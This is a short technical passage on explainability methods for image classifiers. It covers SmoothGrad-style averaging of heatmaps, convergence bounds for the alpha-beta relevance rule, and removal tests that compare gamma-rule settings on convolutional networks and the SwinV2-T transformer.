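SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, and heatmaps can be averaged the same way. The limits determine how quickly the average is guaranteed to converge as the number of copies grows. Binder and colleagues report that the guarantee for the alpha-beta rule does not depend on the size of the weights, unlike those for gradient methods and the epsilon rule.

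The limits are loose. With β = 0, all relevance is positive and adds up to exactly 1, but the formula allows up to 512 after ten layers. They also concern stability rather than faithfulness. The limits are tightest for β = 0, which gave nearly identical maps for different classes in the earlier tests. In the example above, doubling all the weights changes only the overall size of a gradient map, so the picture looks the same once its colours are scaled to its largest value.

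Binder and colleagues also ran removal tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and SwinV2-T, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. Faithfulness worsened when β was too high or when the gamma rule's γ was too low. For SwinV2-T, they considered γ = 10 too low and γ = 1,000 appropriate. Maeß and colleagues got their best removal result on VGG-16 with γ = 0.3, so a setting that works well on a convolutional network can be far too low for a transformer.
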